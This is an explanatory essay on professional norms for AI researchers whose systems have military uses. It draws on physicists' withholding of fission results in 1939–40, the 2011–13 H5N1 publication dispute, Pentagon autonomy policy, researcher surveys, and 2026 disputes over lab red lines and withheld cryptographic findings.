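# Professional norms for AI researchers facing military applications of their systems

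## What a professional norm on weapons work is

Professional norms on weapons work are the rules that scientists and engineers expect one another to follow when their research could help someone make or use a weapon. Such a rule may require a researcher to withhold a finding from publication, turn down a grant, or attach conditions to a sale. Physicists began to argue over these rules in 1939, when the discovery of nuclear fission made an atomic bomb conceivable. Biologists faced the question from 1943, when the US Army opened a biological weapons laboratory. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over it in public since 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement in a military drone programme.

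Weapons-relevant work is research or engineering that materially helps someone make, improve or use a weapon. The author's intention doesn't matter to this definition because much of the disputed knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends. In *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2002) retells a *Chicago Tribune* story about the chemist Phil Eaton, who had synthesised a cube-shaped molecule, octanitrocubane. The newspaper introduced it as the most powerful non-nuclear explosive in the world, while Eaton thought it was gorgeous.

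### The definition and its neighbours

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect one another to follow and penalise one another for breaking, whether or not it is law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) points out that we recognise a breach by the disapproval or stigma it brings, and that people who break a norm usually feel obliged to explain themselves. Its example is the United States, which kept giving reasons why it needed land mines in South Korea and would have had nothing to explain without a norm against mines. Among scientists the penalties are mostly informal, such as colleagues no longer sending invitations, a journal turning down a paper, or a department hiring somebody else.

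Davis has a stricter definition, under which a profession exists only where members of an occupation have organised themselves to serve a moral ideal "beyond what law, market, and morality would otherwise require". He argues that anyone who says "I am a chemist" benefits from the trust other chemists have earned, so a chemist who ignores the shared standards cheats the rest. AI developers may not meet this definition, because they come from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields, and have no single code of ethics that they all accept. The looser definition requires only mutual expectations and some penalty for breaking them, and both can exist well before anyone writes a code.

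Laws, company policies, private convictions and taboos can all forbid the same act as a professional norm, but they fail in different ways. A law binds everyone, and the state enforces it. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, anyone who knowingly develops or stockpiles a biological agent for use as a weapon faces a fine or up to life in prison, whatever their profession. A company policy binds only that firm's staff, and the firm can drop it. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. A private conviction binds one person. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own. Officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why he left, and none of them followed him or were expected to.

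A taboo extends far beyond an occupation and works through horror more than argument. The usual example is the nuclear taboo, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's name for the inhibition against using nuclear weapons first. No country has used one in war since 1945, and the Watson Institute's *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (2018) traces the inhibition to revulsion at such destructive weapons. The taboo covers only their use, so a physicist who designs warheads does not break it, and any rule against designing them would have to come from physicists.

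### Three communities and their paymasters

Most nuclear physicists before 1939 were university researchers on small budgets. The war made the state their employer. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and universities and industrial firms operated its sites under contract. After 1945 the government remained the only lawful American buyer of nuclear weapons. It paid for the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore and for much of university physics. A physicist who wanted to stop working on bombs could go back to teaching, though often on federal money.

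The biologists' history began similarly, with the Army's laboratory at Camp Detrick in Maryland and scientists on loan from universities. But germ weapons never became the field's main work. Most biologists went on working in universities, hospitals and drug companies, and their public funding came largely through health agencies. When President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, most biologists had almost nothing to give up because they had never worked on weapons.

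AI developers mostly work for private companies. The most important here are the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Investors and commercial customers pay for nearly everything, and the military is one buyer among many. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies drive AI. They add that companies racing one another may undervalue national interests. An AI company can refuse military work and stay in business, which a weapons laboratory could not. But its managers answer to investors and many of its staff own shares, so they also have a personal financial reason to accept.

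### Five kinds of norm

Physicists and biologists between them tried four kinds of norm: withholding results, refusing the work, advising governments from the inside, and banning a whole class of weapon. AI companies have added a fifth, which is to sell their systems to militaries with conditions on how they are used.

| Kind of norm | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
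| Holding back results | Researchers and editors in a field | Publishing findings that would materially help someone make a weapon | Journals, funders and colleagues; the state, if it has classified the work |
| Refusing the work | The people who made the promise | Taking part in a named kind of weapons work, or taking money for it | Fellow signers and colleagues, by reproach |
| Advising from inside | Scientists with an official advisory role | Bending technical advice to please the client; disclosing secrets | The government, by ending access; other scientists, by disapproval |
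| Banning a class of weapon | States that join the treaty and, through national law, their residents | Developing, making or stockpiling the weapon | Other states; national courts |
| Selling with conditions | The developer and its military customer | Uses that the contract rules out | The developer, by ending service or going to court; its staff, by protesting or leaving if it gives way |

Withholding results conflicts with a long-standing norm in science. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) included full and open communication among the norms that scientists hold each other to, and called secrecy its opposite. He cites Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist who left important discoveries unpublished. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but found him selfish and anti-social. A researcher who withholds a result for safety breaks one norm to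 keep another, and needs colleagues who can distinguish this from hoarding results.

A refusal pledge is a public promise by individuals not to take part in, or accept money for, a particular kind of weapons work. In the mid-1980s, thousands of American academics signed one against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Such a pledge binds only those who sign it, but a long list of names puts indirect pressure on their colleagues by making it awkward to take the money without giving a reason.

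The inside adviser stays close to the military, accepts its secrecy, and argues against bad ideas where officials will hear the argument. Officials and fellow scientists may punish the adviser for opposite things. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos and later advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Many physicists then shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against him.

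A ban on a class of weapon, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is a law between states, which national statutes apply to individuals. A professional norm is an expectation among scientists themselves, in this case that no respectable biologist would work on such weapons even if the police would never find out. A treaty can exist without that expectation, but its enforcement then depends much more on inspectors.

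The physicists in the bomb programme could not sell their work with conditions, because the government owned the bomb from the start. A frontier lab sells access to a model it still owns, so it can write red lines into the contract. A red line is a use that a developer says it will not permit for any customer. The Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) prefers an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's own limits.

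Here the customer can also punish the supplier for keeping its rule. The department did so in 2026, in a dispute over mass surveillance and armed drones, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that an appeals court had let one such label stand. Red lines at a single lab are company policy, and they become a professional norm only when developers at other labs expect the same limits and think less of a colleague whose employer sells without them.

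### What makes a norm stable

A norm is stable if people still follow it when a change of leaders, a new threat or a large financial offer makes breaking it attractive. A norm that nobody has yet had a reason to break may be stable, but there is no evidence either way.

An observer judging a norm should look at how people respond to violations as well as whether they comply. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, call a norm stable while compliance stays comparatively high and people still describe breaches as breaches. A violation can even strengthen a norm. If a government tortures prisoners, claims an exception and is condemned abroad, both the government and its critics have confirmed that a ban on torture exists. A violation that passes without comment is a bad sign for the norm. Other scholars give more weight to a norm's legal standing, or to how far people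 agree about it in what they say, and according to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) these different measures have often led to competing conclusions. For weapons work, looking at both conduct and criticism is the most practical approach, since much of the conduct is secret and the criticism, or its absence, is easier to see.

One test of a norm is whether it still holds under a new leader, after the people who made it have left. Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as starting with "norm entrepreneurs", committed people who persuade others, usually through an organisation. If enough others join, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads by imitation and peer pressure, and people can eventually take it for granted. Professional training helps with this, as when medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else. A norm at the first stage depends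 on its founders. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker behind the first Geneva Convention, got its rules past that stage by helping to found what became the Red Cross, which went on teaching them to soldiers and publicising violations. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons has likewise survived every president since. If a red line rests only on one chief executive's word, it has no such protection when that person leaves.

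Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm among states reaches its tipping point once roughly a third of them adopt it. Sixty countries backed a ban on land mines by May 1997, and more than 120 had joined the treaty by that December, although the United States stayed out. They also stress that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. This threshold carries over badly to AI because there are only a few frontier labs, and one willing supplier may be enough to defeat a norm meant to keep a capability out of weapons.

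War, or the fear of it, tests a norm by posing a new threat to it. Merton's example is from 1914, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country's cause, and scholars on both sides began disparaging enemy science. Their conduct, at least, broke the norm that science has no nationality. Merton thought the norm survived because the scientists who accused each other of national bias were appealing to the standard they had broken. That seems too generous, since his evidence is mostly what professors declared, and he concedes in a footnote that the quarrel went on after the armistice. The case does show why an observer has to check separately whether scientists follow a norm and whether they reproach others for breaking it, because in wartime they may do one without the other.

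Davis's definition implies that a professional norm should survive a large offer of money, because professional standards require more than the market does. The evidence on AI developers is thin. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) mentions firms that cited the ethical worries of employees or financial backers as a reason not to compete for Pentagon contracts. It also cites the one contemporary study to measure the effect, which found that ethical concerns largely do not deter AI professionals from working with the department. Those at commercial firms who did stay away most often cited discomfort with how the military would use the technology and fear of causing harm. So some AI professionals do object, but probably only a minority, and a generous enough contract will attract engineers unless their peers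 penalize them for accepting it.

Threats and offers of money also change what people argue about, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think this determines whether a norm survives. An engineer who says that labelling objects in drone footage is not really weapons work accepts the rule but disputes what it covers, and such disputes tend to make a rule more precise. An engineer who says that people in a democracy ought to build its weapons is challenging the rule itself, and when such challenges become constant the norm decays. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found support for this pattern across a set of international cases, and also found that the relative power of the challengers mattered in the older ones. All of this work concerns states, so it is only a guide to what happens inside a profession, but the finding about power may be relevant because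 a defence ministry is about as powerful a challenger as a profession could face.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect precise rules to provoke fewer disputes over application than vague ones, and prohibitions to provoke fewer than duties to act. "Do no military work" leaves far more room for dispute than "Do not make anthrax bombs", because armies also buy payroll software, translation and malaria research.

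## Which work counts as military

A norm against military work requires an agreed definition of military work, which AI developers don't have. The widest definition is based on who funds the work. Cook (2021), in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, went through five years of papers at two conferences on AI for games and found 28 with military funding or a co-author from a military organisation. He calls the military's presence there "grossly inappropriate at best". A funding rule can be hard to apply because most papers don't state who paid, and Cook thinks his count is too low for that reason. The rule also treats a game-playing bot the same as a missile seeker if the same agency funded both, and it misses models that a company trains with investors' money and later sells to an army.

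The alternative is to judge the work by what it does, and above all by how many human decisions separate a model's output from somebody getting hurt. The table lists seven cases. The first six are in roughly decreasing order of that number, and the seventh doesn't fit the scale.

| Case | What the model does | What separates it from harm | How existing norms treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and logistics | Pays staff, files documents, forecasts demand for fuel and spare parts | Many decisions, most of them unrelated to any attack | Nearly everyone accepts it |
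| Translation | Turns foreign speech and documents into English | The analyst or commander who acts on the text | Accepted with little discussion |
| Intelligence analysis | Summarises reports, labels vehicles and people in drone footage | Analysts, then whoever orders a strike | Google's staff fought over it in 2018; frontier labs now sell it |
| Ranking targets | Proposes targets and puts them in order | One person's approval | US policy allows it; critics doubt the approval means much |
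| Missile defence | Detects an incoming missile and fires at it | An operator who can stop it, if there is time | Militaries have long accepted it |
| Autonomous attack | Finds, chooses and attacks targets | Nobody, once a commander has activated it | US policy allows it after review; most researchers opposed it in 2019 |
| Bulk analysis of citizens' data | Links records on millions of people into profiles | Nothing, if the loss of privacy is the harm | The law leaves much of it open; Anthropic refuses it |

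The first two cases, office work and fuel forecasting, cause little argument. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a typical office task, in which AI would help run the department's classification of documents. Fuel forecasts do help an army fight, but they help it just as much to deliver flood relief. How close translation comes to causing harm depends on what is being translated. A model translating a maintenance manual is far from any harm, while the same model translating an intercepted call may supply the sentence that leads an officer to order a strike.

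The first public dispute among AI developers over military work concerned intelligence analysis. In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a drone programme that used software to label objects in video. Others would do any shooting, but the protesters thought the labelling was too closely connected to it. Whether intelligence analysis counts as military work depends largely on who reads the output. For example, a summary of a country's grain harvest goes to diplomats, while a summary of one man's daily movements may go to a drone crew.

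### The Pentagon's definition

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes weapons that an operator could interrupt but that would otherwise continue on their own. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not.

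The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in a primer that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A 1980s drone that homes in on radar signals can therefore be autonomous, while a weapon that relies heavily on neural networks may not be. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how soldiers use them. An engineer who has promised to work only on semi-autonomous weapons may therefore be building one that can run fully autonomously.

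Target ranking counts as semi-autonomous. Software may find potential targets, point them out and prioritize the selected ones, provided that the operator keeps control of which targets to attack. The classification therefore depends on what counts as control. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval would be enough, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene. An officer who approved eighty recommendations an hour would formally have selected every target, with an average of forty-five seconds for each.

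Two proposals would change which work counts as military. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software able to select targets and direct weapons by itself should count as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs only on a server. That would still exclude software that ranks targets for a person to approve. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) would include it. The paper calls for extra oversight of any military system that depends on machine learning, carries the risks peculiar to it, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if the system only advises and a human is in charge. This test covers some intelligence analysis but not an old missile interceptor that runs on fixed rules. It seems the better guide for AI developers because it depends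 on what their own product contributes, not on how carefully an officer checks its output.

Missile defence is more autonomous than target ranking and much less controversial. A ship's crew may have seconds to react to a missile, so the system picks the target and fires while an operator supervises. The directive exempts such systems from its senior review if they fire at objects, not people, and protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen.

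The directive bans no weapon outright, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new text also widened the exemption to cover systems that defend unmanned vehicles. Breaking Defense quoted an analyst, Zachary Kallenborn, who thought this made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous attack weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it. They check that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request operator input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, lawyers must review it, and the military must monitor it in service and retest it when the software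 changes. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Commanders and operators must also be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the weapon's use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who understands how a drone swarm picks its targets, and releases it over a chosen area for an hour, can arguably meet the standard without seeing any of the targets. In a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Allied wording is no tighter. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site.

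Even this standard may not last. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. In June President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the timing worried Democrats in Congress because the military had just used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. By early December the department did not appear to have published an updated directive, although it was already setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

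A Senate committee has tried to define the phrase more precisely. Its draft defence bill, summarised in Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would write the existing reviews into law. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon and that the military keeps records of how it chose its targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Until something like the Senate text passes, a developer whose red line depends on the directive, as some contract wording now does, is relying on a document that the Pentagon, its customer, can rewrite.

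Bulk analysis of citizens' data involves no weapon, so the directive doesn't apply. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it covers neither the CIA nor the police and border agencies. Yet domestic mass surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow in 2026, along with fully autonomous weapons. US agencies can buy location records and similar data from commercial brokers, but the cost of having people read it all used to limit what they could do with it. A model removes most of that cost. People object to this use because it gives a government power over its own citizens, so a norm based only on how closely work is connected to a weapon would miss the problem.

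### Why a general-purpose model is harder to place

The engineers who designed a warhead knew what it was for. Pathogens are more ambiguous because vaccine researchers also grow anthrax, so the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Inspecting a general-purpose AI model reveals far less about its use, because the same weights (the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds) can produce a payslip or a target list. The use depends on the instructions, data and surrounding software, which the customer supplies, often on a classified network that the developer's staff can't see.

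Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that many military systems use models from civilian research and that the researchers are often unaware of it. Their examples include Defense Llama, which the American contractor Scale AI offers for command and targeting work, and ChatBIT, from researchers tied to the Chinese military. Both were built on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download, so Meta's engineers contributed to both systems without working for either military.

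A definition of weapons-relevant work that counts any material help, regardless of intention, is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Better reasoning improves a model at nearly everything, including planning strikes. If every such improvement counts, then everyone at a frontier lab does weapons work, and a norm against it would forbid the whole occupation. The norm probably has to apply to narrower acts, such as training a model further on targeting data, connecting it to a weapon's controls, or helping a unit use it to plan attacks. These tasks have a specifically military purpose, and an engineer can refuse them when asked. The people who trained the underlying model get no such request, and their work is finished long before a commander uses it. Only the company's terms of access can restrict that use, and the company has little way to enforce them if the model's weights are downloadable.

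Testing is difficult for the same reason. The department's own ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for tests within those uses. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A weapons manufacturer can test for that because it knows where the weapon will be used, but a lab that never learns how its model is used can't, so the duty falls on the military or on a contractor in between. The directive also calls for a fresh review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms take it outside the original approval, which is awkward for a supplier that replaces its models every few months.

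### What researchers thought in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers about three of the seven cases in September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of the three cases, chosen at random, and rated their support for other researchers' work on them from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

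Autonomous weapons averaged −1.3, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies −0.3, and military logistics +0.5. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed autonomous weapons, 20% surveillance and 6% logistics. These researchers distinguished between kinds of military work, which helps explain how strong opposition to autonomous weapons can coexist with the finding that ethical concerns mostly don't keep AI professionals from working with the Pentagon. Distrust of the military probably also played a part. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in its military at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public a year earlier.

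The survey also asked opponents of autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on them. Of these, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, and 42% (31% of researchers overall) said they would resign or threaten to. The second figure may overstate how many would resign, because it includes people who would only threaten to, and saying either in a survey is easier than doing it. People who answered the survey were also more likely to work in universities than people who didn't, and few universities were likely to build autonomous weapons, so many respondents were unlikely to face the choice. What staff did when their employers signed military contracts is better evidence.

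A 2020 survey of AI professionals based in the United States, by Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page, found more opposition to battlefield uses than to others. Zhang and colleagues found their own results consistent with it. The survey's title includes both "Cool projects" and "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine", which gives some idea of the range of opinion.

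Both surveys predate the current market, in which labs have to decide whether to license general-purpose models to defence ministries. The 2019 survey covered three applications that somebody would have had to build on purpose. Company restrictions have since narrowed. Google's 2018 promise covered weapons in general, while Anthropic's two limits in 2026 did not rule out target ranking as long as a person approved the target. Researchers' views may have shifted in the same direction, but the 2019 answers can't show whether they did.

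## Holding back results that could help make weapons

Withholding a result fails if even one colleague publishes it, whereas refusing weapons work deprives that work of one researcher's labor whatever colleagues do. A norm of secrecy therefore needs the agreement of almost everyone who could publish, including rivals abroad, before the result is out.

Withholding a result makes sense only if so few people have it that someone can persuade them all to keep it secret, and if outsiders would take long enough to rediscover it for the delay to be worthwhile. Researchers must also trust someone to decide what stays unpublished and who may read it. Nuclear physicists tried to organise this twice, in 1939 and 1940, and the second attempt worked.

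### Uranium, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus hit by a neutron releases more neutrons that hit other nuclei. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes his 1935 proposal that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea.

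In January 1939 Szilard, now in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. He wanted physicists to keep quiet if they found that fission released more neutrons, which could lead to a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

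On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was the most likely to find the neutrons. He explained that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not ask him to keep anything secret. No cable came, and Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

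The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said "after all this is a democracy" and agreed to go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay printing. Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could work. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

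While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends recruited other physicists. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled his old friend Halban with a plan to delay publication without costing anyone credit. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to fix the date of discovery, and editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to the plan. The editor of the *Physical Review* and a group in Washington that had also observed neutrons joined too, but the French, the main group still missing, had not.

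Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington work. Szilard explained that the Washington neutrons were a harmless side effect. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing now. He also wanted to publish because he believed in an international fellowship of scientists, needed money to develop nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

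Pegram then decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that the news was out, but the physicist had heard them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the authorities, which led to official research there. Weart believes that Szilard's group nearly succeeded. He may overstate how close they came, since the plan also required laboratories in four countries to share manuscripts without any reaching Berlin.

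Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld a long paper of his own on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. The government did nothing, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

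Anderson and Fermi withheld the result with the most famous consequences. They had found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few neutrons, and the kind of reactor they wanted needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy, also asked him, and Fermi kept the result quiet. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

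Weart is right to be cautious in writing that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The American figure would have corrected a German mistake, but Germany would still have needed very pure graphite, a working reactor and years of engineering. The secrecy was valuable only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong. It also misled allied physicists in Britain, who followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water.

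In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper by implying that there was an official policy. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process but missed its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Physicists had published such results freely a year earlier, so the protests are good evidence that a norm of withholding them now existed.

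Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned the norm into a procedure. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, a scientists' body that advises the government, and wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Weart dates this to about June, while Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, puts Breit's original proposal in April. Breit circulated doubtful papers among a few colleagues and then told the editor whether to publish. He told authors that he expected their papers to be printed eventually, with the original dates and a note acknowledging their public spirit. According to Smyth, the arrangement was voluntary, was extended to other fields of military interest, and was still nominally in force in June 1945.

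Breit needed far fewer people to agree than Szilard had. The war had already silenced the Europeans, so nobody had to persuade the physicists in Paris. American physicists published in a few journals, and once the editors had agreed, an author who wanted to publish anyway had almost nowhere to do so. A single committee made the decisions, so physicists didn't have to rely on one another's private promises. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now nearly on a war footing. The committee didn't have to hold out alone for long, because war work soon absorbed most physicists and left few papers to review.

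### Bird flu, 2011 to 2013

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects, and the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

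On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced that the board had advised publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never recommended this before. The journals were willing to consider it if the government could get the full text to people who needed it, such as scientists watching for dangerous strains in poultry, but the government never found a workable way to do that.

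On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended to a year. A pause goes further than redaction because it prevents new results instead of hiding finished ones. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board read revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiment had not died. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations would help scientists spot dangerous strains. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export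 licence.

American policy has since concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund, which avoids the problem of hiding a result that already exists. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review risky projects on a list of dangerous pathogens. In October 2014 it stopped paying for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it began reviewing such experiments case by case instead. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered officials to write a replacement within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous work of this kind in the meantime. They missed the deadline. The dispute led to a system of grant review that each administration has rewritten, but not to an agreed procedure for withholding a finished paper.

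### Unpublished attacks on encryption, 2026

A method for breaking encryption is at least close to a weapon, because it could let an attacker read an enemy's messages or pass off malicious software as a genuine update. AI labs began finding such methods in 2026 and at first published them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two improved attacks that its researchers found with one of its models, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further work on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards, and outside cryptographers judged that this work posed no threat to systems in use.

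Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of some other findings. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They said the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which mathematicians designed to resist future quantum computers.

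The government had referred to the findings three days earlier. In a joint statement with two other offices, the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a more alarming press release the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat" and urged the owners of national security systems to change their encryption at once.

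The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research, not just withhold results, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks had been going on since the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. It also reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. The agency disputed these accounts on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement does not mention a pause.

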